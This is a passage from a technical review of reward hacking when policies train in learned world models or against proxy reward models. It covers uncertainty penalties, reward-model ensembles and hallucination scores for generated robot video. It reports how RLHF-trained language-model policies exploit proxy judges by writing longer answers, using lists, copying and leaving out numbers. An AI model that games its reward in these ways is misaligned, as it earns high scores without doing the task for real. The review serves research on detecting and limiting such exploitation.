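The standard uncertainty penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot collect more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained a model of the environment's dynamics on the recordings and then trained a policy inside it, replacing the reward R for each state and action with

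R − λu

Here u is an estimate of how wrong the model is for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (Papers usually write the reward as r, which here stands for the correlation between judges.)

The argument for the penalty runs as follows. A policy's total reward, or return, differs between the model and reality only because the model sometimes predicts the wrong next state. Each wrong prediction changes the return by an amount that depends on how wrong it is and on how much reward is still at stake. When rewards are bounded, there is a λ for which this amount is never more than λ times the size of the error. So if u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, subtracting λu at each step removes at least as much reward as the mistakes could have added, and

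true return ≥ penalised return in the model

A policy's true return is then at least its return under the penalised reward. Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy's true return is at least that of any other policy minus twice the other policy's total penalty. The factor is two because the model's estimate of the other policy's return may already be too low by the full λu before the penalty subtracts another λu.

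All of this depends on u being large wherever the model is wrong. Yu and colleagues call such an estimate *admissible* and acknowledge that theirs is not guaranteed to be. They train several dynamics models, each of which predicts a range of outcomes, and use the widest range as u. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later methods usually use disagreement between the models instead. This has the same weakness as disagreement between judges. If models trained on the same recordings make the same mistake, they agree, and u is small where it needs to be large.

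The basic proof assumes that the reward function is known. Yu and colleagues extend it to a learned reward by requiring u to cover errors in the predicted reward as well. If a fallible judge supplies the reward, an uncertainty estimate based only on the generated video would therefore give no lower bound on true success.

### A confident mistake, and a penalty that is too large

The arm and the block illustrate both ways a penalty can fail. In this invented example, an attempt is a single choice, the reward is 1 for success, and the penalised reward is the imagined success rate minus λu. For a single choice, λ = 1 is enough for the lower bound, provided u is at least the difference between the imagined and real success rates. The arm can grip the block from above, which is common in the recordings, or from the side, which is rare in them but works better. It can also brush the block's edge,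 which never works. The last two rows show the brush twice, once where the estimate of u detects the model's error and once where it doesn't.

| Action | Imagined success | Real success | u | Penalised reward, λ = 1 | Penalised reward, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip from above | 40% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Grip from the side | 70% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Brush the edge, error detected | 60% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
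| Brush the edge, error missed | 60% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

When u detects the error and λ = 1, the side grip has the highest penalised reward and the policy learns to succeed 70% of the time. When u misses the error, brushing the edge has the highest penalised reward and the policy learns to fail every time. Without a penalty it would have chosen the side grip, since 70% is more than 60%. In that case the penalty makes the policy worse because it lowers the reward for the unfamiliar grip that works but not for the familiar-looking mistake.

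Raising λ to 3 doesn't help. If u misses the error, brushing still scores highest, by a wider margin than before. If u detects it, the penalty outweighs the advantage of the side grip, and the policy grips from above at 40%. The lower bound still holds at λ = 3 when u is admissible, but the reward it guarantees falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Yu and colleagues recommend a larger λ when u underestimates the true error. That works if u is too small by the same factor everywhere, but no value of λ can correct a u that ranks the wrong actions as safe.

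The theory can prescribe a very large λ. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 (each step counts 1% less than the one before), the general formula gives λ = 99. An error of one percentage point in the model's predictions would then incur a penalty of about one step's maximum reward, which would rule out nearly everything useful the policy might learn. In practice, researchers tune λ, but tuning it properly requires knowing how policies perform in reality, and researchers usually train in a model because real trials are scarce.

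### What MOPO's results support

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it. This made a large difference on two tasks where the policy had to depart from the recorded behaviour. A simulated running robot that had to learn to jump scored 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, averaged over six runs. A four-legged robot that had to run in a new direction scored 2,531 with it and 19 without. On a standard benchmark task using the same running robot, the two versions scored almost the same (6,406 and 6,409). Where they could use the model's true error as the penalty instead of their estimate, the results were similar, so the estimate seems to have been good enough on these tasks. These models predicted short lists of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. Generated video is much harder to get right, and an uncertainty estimate that works for these models may not work for video.

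There is also some doubt about why penalties help. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. With no model error left to penalise, every uncertainty penalty became zero. The methods then failed completely on most tasks, whereas performance should have improved if model error had been the whole problem.

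The cause was the short rollouts that these methods use to stop errors from building up. The policy can reach some states only on the last step of a rollout, so it never tries any actions from them. The method still uses its estimates of future reward in those states to train its estimates elsewhere, and optimisation pushes the policy towards whichever ones are too high. The estimates grew so large that they would have required rewards of around 10⁸, while the rewards the policy received in the model stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues conclude that on standard benchmarks, penalties mostly worked by accidentally steering the policy away from these states.

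This makes good benchmark results weaker evidence that a penalty prevents exploitation of a faulty model. It doesn't affect the lower bound, which concerns complete rollouts. The failure also requires a learned estimate of what happens after the imagined rollout ends, so it should not arise in a system like Wang and colleagues', which generates the whole attempt and rewards only the final verdict.

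## Experiments with ensembles of reward models

In theory, an ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Experiments are needed to show how different those mistakes remain once a policy trains against the members. The cleanest experiments use language models, where the policy writes text and a *reward model*, which corresponds to a judge, scores each response.

### A stronger model in place of the truth

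To measure exploitation, researchers need to know how good each response really is, and asking people about every response would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a cheaper design in 2023, and later studies copied it:

1. A large reward model, the *gold* model, replaces human judgment. Its score counts as the truth.
2. The starting policy writes two responses to each prompt and the gold model picks the better one. Smaller *proxy* reward models learn from these choices.
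3. The policy then optimises the proxy's score. The gold model scores the same responses, but its score never reaches the policy.

If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy, a pattern known in this literature as *overoptimisation*. The design gives every response a true score, which studies of training in world models almost never have. Its weakness is that the gold model is treated as correct by definition, so its mistakes go unnoticed.

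Researchers optimize against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, they sample n responses from a fixed policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they train the policy itself, usually with PPO. KL divergence measures how far either method has moved the outputs from those of the starting policy. For best-of-n it is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 8.4 when n is 12,500. In reinforcement learning, researchers often subtract a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward for responses that have become much more likely since training began.

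### Five copies with different seeds

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and each ensemble contained five of the same size. The five started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same 46,000 prompts. They differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the gold model's choices to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

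The experiments compared three ways of combining the ensemble members' scores. *Mean* optimisation averages them, *worst-case* optimisation takes the lowest, and *uncertainty-weighted* optimisation takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance. Suppose four members give a bad response 0 and one faulty member gives it 5, while all five give a decent response 0.5. Mean optimisation favours the bad response, which has a mean of 1. The other two methods favour the decent response, because the bad response has a worst-case score of 0 and, with λ = 0.5, an uncertainty-weighted score of 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.

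With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and best-of-n selection, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules never overoptimised, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which limited how much the policy improved. Consistent with this, when labels were noisy, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times during training under mean optimisation but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule.

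The percentage gains are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. The win rate, which is how often the gold model prefers the ensemble's response to a single reward model's, is clearer. With 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the uncertainty-weighted rule won 58.2% of comparisons under best-of-n and 63.0% after reinforcement learning, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sizes, also with noisy labels, gave these win rates:

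| Proxy size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, uncertainty-weighted | PPO, mean | PPO, uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

So the choice of rule matters more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n selection. Ensemble size mattered less. Going from three members to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little. Coste and colleagues also found that a proxy's validation loss did not predict whether a policy would exploit it. The member with the highest loss was not overoptimised, while some with lower losses were.

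Random label flips favour no particular kind of response, but human raters may consistently prefer, for example, longer answers. Such a preference would push all five members of the ensemble in the same direction. The experiment therefore leaves out the kind of error that theory suggests an ensemble cannot fix.

### Members with different pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task. A *pretrain ensemble* has one model from each of the five pretraining runs, and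 a *finetune ensemble* has five models from the same run. The researchers scored the results with a larger T5 reward model.

The 25 models performed similarly on validation data. For TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models had an accuracy of about 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed more when one model was used to choose the best of 64 summaries. That model's own average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88, while models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries 2.63 and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Judged by models from other runs, about a quarter of the apparent gain was not real, and checking with a model from the same run would have revealed less than half of that exaggeration. This limitation matters for held-out judges as well as ensembles.

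The table shows how often the larger T5 model preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy, using mean scores. The helpfulness task is to reply as an assistant, and it uses the best of 32 responses instead of 64.

| Task and size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
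| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The order is the same in every row, but the gains are modest, and making the reward model larger helped far more than using either kind of ensemble. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of pretrain ensembles depended on the size of the reward model. On TL;DR with the weakest KL penalty, the 770-million-parameter models scored 1.43 alone, 1.56 as a finetune ensemble and 2.04 as a pretrain ensemble. At 3 billion parameters, the two ensembles scored almost the same (2.36 and 2.37, against 1.73 for a single model). At 220 million, the single model and both ensembles overoptimised.

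The cautious rules that did well for Coste and colleagues had little advantage here. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. This may be because Coste and colleagues added random noise, which makes individual members erratic, whereas the members trained on human labels were more often wrong together.

Eisenstein and colleagues also used a second evaluator, a PaLM 2 model that was not trained on the preference data. It also rated ensembles higher, but it detected more exploitation in reinforcement learning than the larger T5 model did. An evaluator trained on the same data as the proxies can evidently make the same errors.

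Five hacks survived in the pretrain ensemble because the members agreed on them:

| Task | What the policy learned | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Answering with lists | From about 8% of responses in the preference data to about 50% |
| TL;DR | Writing longer summaries | Length doubled |
| TL;DR | Copying from the post | Longest copied stretch doubled |
| Factual summaries | Writing shorter summaries | Length fell rapidly |
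| Factual summaries | Leaving out numbers | Share of outputs with numbers fell rapidly |

The preference data favoured longer summaries only slightly, but training amplified this preference until the policy habitually wrote longer summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from their training data. The policy moves into that region, where the ensemble members extrapolate the same way and therefore agree.

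### What later work changed

Later experiments mostly confirm this limit. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxies of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Four-member ensembles still overoptimised under both cautious rules. The researchers separated responses by whether they contained any word fragment that was implausible at that point, given the proxy's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving only familiar fragments and on 58.1% of the others, and responses with unfamiliar fragments became more common during training. The researchers' own method, which gives unfamiliar fragments the lowest possible value, kept the gold score rising. As usual when a method's inventors run the baselines, the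 comparison favours their method, but the proxy's drop in accuracy does not depend on that comparison.

Using more varied models in the ensemble was not enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an ensemble of four language models from different families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral), one of which was also the model in training. The task was school-level maths, where answers are right or wrong, so accuracy could be measured without a gold model. The averaged reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but after an initial improvement, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. A stricter rule than averaging might have delayed this.

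Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three combination rules are versions of one formula. For scores r from the members, the cautious reward is

−β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

A very large β gives approximately the mean, and a β near zero gives approximately the lowest score. Keeping the first two terms of the formula's expansion gives the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). This approximation can be poor. For the bad response with scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, the full formula at β = 1 gives 0.22, but the uncertainty-weighted rule gave −1, which is lower than any member's score. If all five members give 5, the formula returns 5 for any β, so none of the three rules removes an error that all the members share.

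The main practical change has been in computing time. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) tried to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single reward model. They copied some of the model's layers into eight *experts*. One expert was always active, and a learned router chose among the other seven. After training on preference data, they merged the experts into one model of the original size by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The merged model scored a batch of responses in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took 1,544. Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for the ordinary model and four for the ensemble.

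GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, then compared the responses of the trained policies. The policy from the best merged model won 36.4% of comparisons with the policy from the ordinary reward model and lost 21.3%, with the rest tied. Against the policy trained on the mean of a four-member ensemble, it won 22.0% and lost 17.6%. The policy from a merged model with fewer active experts won only 11.8% against the same ensemble and lost 17.1%. Merging therefore seems to match an ensemble with a quarter of the compute at run time, but not to beat it reliably. The gold scores still declined after peaking, and they may understate the exploitation because the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. The ordinary reward model was also a weak baseline, since on one test set it picked the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is below chance.

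The experts all begin as copies of one trained model, so they have even more in common than the members of a pretrain ensemble. Averaging parameters also requires members with the same architecture. Merging is therefore a low-compute substitute for an ensemble of closely related models, but it cannot combine reward models from different model families.

Work on image generators is closer to video. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on several rewards at once reduced and delayed reward hacking, although shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes high-scoring images full of visible artefacts across a wide range of reward settings. A robot policy has fewer ways to manufacture a convincing picture than an image generator, which controls every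 pixel its reward model sees. The policy controls only the arm's actions, and the world model generates the pixels.

### Whether this carries over to judges of generated video

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a policy in a world model on the combined verdicts of several success classifiers or VLM judges. *World-Env* (2025) uses one VLM-based reward model to score imagined attempts. *World-Gymnast* (2026) asks GPT-4o for a score of 0 or 1 and warns in the prompt that the video may contain artefacts. *VLAW* applies a threshold to the output of one learned reward model, and Wang and colleagues sample several answers from one judge.

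*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) comes closest to an ensemble experiment. It has most of the necessary components but uses each reward separately. It compares policies trained in learned world models with three different rewards: a small classifier trained on 3,000 simulated attempts, an off-the-shelf VLM, and a measure of how closely the generated scene resembles an image of the goal. It then evaluates each policy with the simulator's own success test.

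The language-model results probably apply to judge error, since the mechanism is the same. Gumbsch and colleagues observed that one off-the-shelf VLM was biased towards passing an attempt as soon as the gripper lifted the object. Other off-the-shelf VLMs might share this bias, and if so, a panel of them would teach the policy to lift the object and stop.

Robot judges seem to differ enough to make combining them worthwhile. *Large Reward Models* (2026) compares an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL with a specialised judge by using their progress scores to weight recorded robot data for imitation, with 60 real trials per task. On opening a drawer, the policy's success rate was 46.7% without either judge, 18.3% with Qwen3-VL and 61.7% with the specialised judge. On pulling a tissue from a box, Qwen3-VL did slightly better (95.0% against 88.3%). However, the paper's three specialised judges all come from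 one pretrained VLM, so an ensemble of them would resemble the weaker finetune ensembles.

The settings that worked for text would also need changing. Success scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so an uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 can remove at most 0.125 from the reward. If four of five judges pass a rollout, this rule lowers its reward only from 0.80 to 0.72, while the worst-case rule would lower it to zero.

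These text experiments have no equivalent of generator error. A stronger judge watching the same video would mostly miss this error, so a gold standard for video has to come from elsewhere. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) gets better labels by running the same actions in a simulator, then trains a scorer to predict the quality of the execution from the imagined video. A scorer trained this way could learn to recognize hallucinated successes, if these have consistent visual features.

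### Judges that receive different inputs

Members could also differ in what they observe, such as the camera, the frame rate or the type of data. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) gives a reason to expect that judges that see different frames will make different errors. In some frames the arm hides the object, while others show misleading intermediate poses or come after the clearest moment of completion. The method therefore chooses one informative frame and queries a VLM about it once. But even with an unobstructed view, the VLM performed poorly when the arm was far from the positions in expert recordings. A policy that explores will visit such positions, and changing the frame rate would not make them familiar to any member.

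*RoboWorld* (2026) uses GPT-4o to evaluate policies in generated video, and the results were worse when GPT-4o also used the wrist camera's view to decide success. The paper attributes this to generated wrist video having more artefacts. A panel that required unanimous approval might therefore reject many genuine successes if one of its judges used the wrist camera. *RoboWorld* also splits each video in two and keeps the higher of the two scores, whereas a worst-case rule would keep the lower. If each half had an independent 5% chance of a false pass, the whole video would have nearly a 10% chance.

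*NORA-1.5* (2025) is the closest example of a reward that combines scores with different inputs. One score uses a world model to assess progress towards the goal, and the other assesses the actions. A score based only on the actions doesn't depend on the generated frames, so it could be low even when a hallucinated success misleads judges that rely on those frames. It would be a weak judge of success by itself, because an unusual action may still work.

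### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could start, without training anything, by counting the failed attempts that every judge in a panel marks as successful. They could use the recorded LIBERO attempts on which Wang and colleagues tested their judges, about 10,000 from each of four suites. These frames come from the simulator, so generator errors would not affect the count.

The decisive test would train copies of one policy in the same frozen world model, each with a different judging setup: a single judge, a panel fine-tuned from one VLM, a panel drawn from different model families, and a panel whose judges receive different inputs. A fifth copy should train on a single judge with a stricter threshold, because a panel that must be unanimous passes fewer rollouts, and some of its benefit may come from strictness alone.

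At each checkpoint, the researchers would replay the actions from the rewarded rollouts in LIBERO, from the same starting states, and report the false-success share and the true success rate. *WorldArena 2.0* notes that a simulator cannot score generated video directly, because its success test needs the exact positions of objects. Replaying the actions avoids this problem. If the rollouts were independent, about 250 rewarded ones per condition would be enough to detect a fall in the false-success share from 20% to 11% four times out of five. Several training runs per condition would matter more than extra rollouts, because two runs with the same judges may lead to different hacks.

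People should then watch the false successes that even the most varied ensemble accepts. If they can see that the task failed, the reward models share a mistake, and a better reward model would help. If the video looks like a success to them too, the error comes from the world model.

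## Experiments with uncertainty penalties

When a false success convinces people as well as judges, the remaining defence inside the generated world is an estimate of how wrong the world model might be. An uncertainty penalty based on this estimate protects the policy only if the estimate is large wherever the model is wrong. Experiments suggest this holds fairly well when the model predicts a short list of numbers. It is less reliable when the model predicts compressed images, and nobody has really tested it for generated video.

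### Walking robots and lists of numbers

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, trained walking policies for two physical robots from fixed recordings. Their world model predicts the robot's physical state rather than images. For ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, it predicts 45 numbers for each fiftieth of a second: the body's velocity, rotation and tilt, and the position, speed and torque of each of 12 joints. It also predicts which parts of the robot touch something. A fixed formula rewards following a commanded velocity and penalizes tilting, wasted effort and unwanted contact. Because no judge is involved, any false reward comes from the world model.

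A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of recent steps, feeds five small output networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next observation. The world model's prediction is the average of the five means, and the uncertainty estimate u is the variance between them. The penalty leaves out the variances that the networks predict, which measure randomness in the environment. PPO then trains the policy on the reward R − λu, using 4,096 imagined robots at a time, each running for 100 steps (two seconds).

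On ANYmal D recordings, u tracked the error, even though the five networks share everything except their final layers and might be expected to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues gave the model 32 real steps and then let it continue from its own predictions. Both the error and u grew as the rollout went on.

They then varied λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the world model and failed outside it, colliding with things or not walking at all. With λ at 2.0 or above, the robots stood still or made small, useless movements. At 1.0, they walked well. The same pattern appeared on the physical robots, where the team compared 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0.

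This experiment is the most direct evidence in this section that a penalty reduces exploitation, because it compares imagined reward with real performance at several penalty strengths. The weakly penalised policies collected high but false rewards in the model itself, so the result also avoids Sims and colleagues' concern that penalties mostly correct runaway estimates of future reward.

The useful range of λ can be narrow. In this experiment, halving or doubling the working value of 1.0 ruined the policy, and Li and colleagues could identify that value only by running policies outside the world model. It is unlikely to transfer to another system, because λ multiplies a variance whose size depends on the model and its units.

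The team also compared the method with a version that used the same type of world model and the same PPO training but no ensemble or penalty. They tested both in simulation on a reaching task for a robot arm and on walking tasks for the two robots. The version without the penalty led to falls and collisions on the walking tasks, but it did better on the arm when the recordings covered enough of the task. A penalty probably matters less when the policy has little reason to leave the recorded data.

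The scores on the physical ANYmal D depended heavily on the mixture of recordings, with the total fixed at a million steps:

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88 ± 0.01. The best mixture therefore matched or slightly beat the simulator-trained policy. Every row uses the penalty, so the table doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

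The last row shows a drop, though, which Li and colleagues attribute to the lack of risky events, such as falls, in the real recordings. Failures on the robot became more common as the share of real data grew. If the penalty had become too cautious, the robot should have stood still instead. More likely, the five networks had seen so few falls that they sometimes agreed the robot would stay upright.

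### Compressed images, where uncertainty can fall as error grows

Predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation, so agents such as Dreamer compress each image into a *latent state*, a few hundred numbers that summarise the scene, and predict future latent states instead. Researchers have often applied ensemble penalties to these models, assuming that disagreement within the ensemble still indicates error. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Dreamer's world model.

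They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, with five random seeds per task. Alongside each world model, they trained five small networks to predict the next latent state and used the networks' disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. They also trained a decoder to read the body's position from the latent state. This let them take a 50-step imagined rollout, run the same actions in the simulator from the same starting point, and measure how far apart the two bodies ended up.

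They started some rollouts from the states with the lowest uncertainty and others from the states with the highest:

- From familiar states, the error grew throughout the rollout while uncertainty stayed low and flat.
- From unfamiliar states, uncertainty began high and soon fell to the familiar level, while the error kept growing.

To test whether a faulty decoder caused the error, Berger and colleagues let the model see a real image before each one-step prediction. Those predictions stayed accurate from familiar states with the same decoder, so the error comes mainly from the model continuing to predict without new images.

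Berger and colleagues explain this by an *attractor*, a region of latent states that the model has seen often in training and towards which imagined rollouts drift. When a rollout starts in an unfamiliar state, the model moves it step by step towards familiar ones, where the five networks agree again. By contrast, when a comparable ensemble predicted joint positions directly on a similar running task, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high. The researchers base the attractor on two-dimensional plots of the latent states and treat it as an observation, not an established mechanism. Their measurements of error and uncertainty don't depend on this explanation.

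The drift also makes the model's predicted rewards systematically higher than the rewards from running the same actions in the simulator. Familiar states tend to be those a trained agent visits when it is doing well, so a rollout that drifts towards them also appears to be going well. In the running example, an arm in an awkward position would drift into the middle of a normal successful grasp in the imagined rollout.

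This is less damaging to the theory than it seems, because the lower bound needs u to cover only the error of each single step, provided λ is large enough for the penalty on one bad step to offset all the reward that might follow. In practice λ is much smaller. Suppose a rollout jumps to a familiar state, with u at 0.5 for two steps, and then collects a reward of 1 on each of the next 40 steps. With λ = 1, the total penalty is 1 and the total false reward is 40. Rollouts that start in familiar states may have no spike in u to penalise.

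Berger and colleagues did not train a policy with a penalty, so their results don't show how much exploitation a penalty would fail to prevent. They tested one family of models on tasks that give reward at nearly every step. A video generator has a different design, but it also learns what usually happens, and might show an odd grasp as an ordinary one.

### Discarding rollouts beyond the knowledge boundary

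*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses the same kind of disagreement in DreamerV3, but discards rollouts instead of reducing rewards. The *knowledge boundary* is the edge of the region where the world model's predictions are reliable. Five small networks predict the features of the next image, and the variance of their predictions serves as the measure of uncertainty.

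Uncertainty normally rises with each imagined step, so a single threshold would flag most late steps. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running mean and standard deviation for each step of the rollout. They flag a state if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that step, and discard the rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. The policy then learns from the remaining rollouts. This version did better than one with a threshold pooled across all steps.

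Liu and colleagues instead add a multiple of the same uncertainty to the reward, so that the agent seeks out situations its world model predicts badly. This makes sense for their agent because it keeps acting in the real environment, and the new experience corrects the model. A policy trained only on generated video would never get that correction, and the bonus would reward it for finding hallucinations.

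The full method beat DreamerV3 on every task tested. After 100,000 steps in CARLA, a driving simulator, it averaged a reward of 476 over five seeds, against 375 for DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was also higher (3,064 against 2,449), but it drove further, and crash intensity per metre was about equal. On six simulated control tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608. Liu and colleagues chose these six tasks and the five Atari games they tested partly because DreamerV3 struggles on them, so the average gain over a full benchmark could be smaller.

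Most of these comparisons combine the filter with the exploration bonus. Liu and colleagues tested the filter alone only in CARLA, where it beat DreamerV3 but did worse than the full method. They report only final performance, which can't show whether the filter removed false rewards.

The filter could let exploitation through in two ways. Its threshold is relative to recent rollouts, so if most rollouts become less reliable together, the running mean rises and the filter passes them. The filter is also designed to allow short spikes in uncertainty, because useful exploration causes them. But Berger and colleagues saw the same pattern, a short spike followed by low uncertainty, when an unfamiliar rollout drifted back to familiar states.

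### A learned hallucination score for generated video

An ensemble of video generators would be very demanding to train and run. *HaWMPO* instead trains a separate, smaller model to predict how wrong a piece of generated video is. To make its training examples, the researchers take recorded robot attempts, successful and failed, and have the world model generate video from the recorded actions in chunks of eight frames. They score each chunk on four measures:

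- **Depth:** whether distances in the scene match those in the real frames.
- **Motion:** whether points in the image move along the same paths as in the real frames.
- **Features:** whether DINOv3, a pretrained image model, represents the generated and real frames similarly.
- **Image quality:** how good the frames look according to MUSIQ, a model that rates pictures without any reference.

They rescale each measure to run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), average the four, and subtract the average from 1. The hallucination model learns to predict this number from the generated chunk, the actions, the current frame and the first frame of the attempt. It doesn't need the real frames once trained, which is what makes it usable on imagined rollouts. During policy training, the reward R for a chunk becomes

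(1 − αH)R

where H is the predicted hallucination score and α sets the strength of the penalty.

### How much the score can suppress

A penalty that multiplies the reward is weaker than one that subtracts from it. With α = 0.3, the setting used for most of the reported results, even a chunk with the worst possible score keeps 70% of its reward. A false success therefore always earns more than a correctly judged failure that earns 0. Under R − λu, a false success can fall to zero or below.

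The update rule weakens the penalty further, because it compares attempts within a group of eight and divides by the spread of their rewards. In a hypothetical group, two attempts are genuine successes (H = 0.1), two are false successes (H = 0.6) and four are failures. Each success has a raw reward of 1. The table gives the advantages for this group, and for a false success that is the only rewarded attempt in its group.

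| Penalty | Genuine success | False success | Lone false success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.94 | +0.94 | +2.47 |
| α = 0.3 | +1.08 | +0.77 | +2.47 |
| α = 1 | +1.45 | +0.19 | +2.47 |

With α = 0.3, the update still strongly favours the false success. With α = 1, it is close to neutral, provided the group also contains genuine successes. When the false success is the only success in its group, the penalty has no effect at any of these settings, because shrinking the only reward shrinks the group's spread by the same factor. This happens on hard tasks, where false successes make up the largest share of rewards.

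The penalty can also fail because of timing, since it reduces each chunk's reward using only that chunk's score. Suppose the gripper closes on the corner of the block and the world model wrongly shows the block rising. The task is not yet complete, so a reward model that looks for completion will probably give this chunk little or no reward to reduce. Later the video shows the arm carrying the block and lowering it into the box. That part may be accurate given the frames before it, so H is low and the penalty barely reduces the reward. As in Berger and colleagues' experiment, each step can look reliable after the rollout as a whole has gone wrong.

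### The test on 50 chunks

The researchers checked the score against human labels on 50 chunks from 50 LIBERO attempts, five for each of ten tasks. People marked 18 chunks as hallucinated and 32 as clean. The researchers used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated chunk scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Score | Needs the real frames | AUROC | 95% interval |
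|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination model | No | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Features only | Yes | 0.91 | 0.82 to 0.97 |
| Depth only | Yes | 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| Motion only | Yes | 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| Image quality only | No | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.48 |

The hallucination model ordered 540 of the 576 possible pairs correctly. This is a good result for a model that has no access to the real outcomes, but the intervals are too wide to show that it outperforms the three measures that use them.

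The AUROC of 0.31 for image quality means that hallucinated chunks usually looked better than accurate ones. The sample is small, but the researchers also found that image quality had almost no relation to the other three measures in their training data. They conclude that it should not be used to judge hallucination, yet it still makes up a quarter of the score that the hallucination model learns to predict.

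The test doesn't show whether the score detects false successes. It covers all kinds of visible mismatch, and a false grasp may change only a small patch of the image while depth, motion and features match almost everywhere else. The test also uses LIBERO attempts gathered for evaluation, not rollouts from a policy trained against the score, and such a policy may have drifted towards hallucinations that the score misses. The algorithm updates neither the world model nor the hallucination model during policy training, so they can't adapt as the policy changes.

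### Success rates with and without the score

The clearest evidence of the penalty's effect is the researchers' comparison of the system with and without the score. Each entry gives the LIBERO success rate without the score, then with it at α = 0.3.

| Suite | 80 training steps | 120 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.6 → 73.2 | 64.6 → 74.4 | 69.2 → 77.2 |
| Object | 50.4 → 52.8 | 54.2 → 52.8 | 49.6 → 52.2 |
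| Goal | 60.4 → 60.2 | 62.4 → 60.6 | 64.0 → 61.6 |

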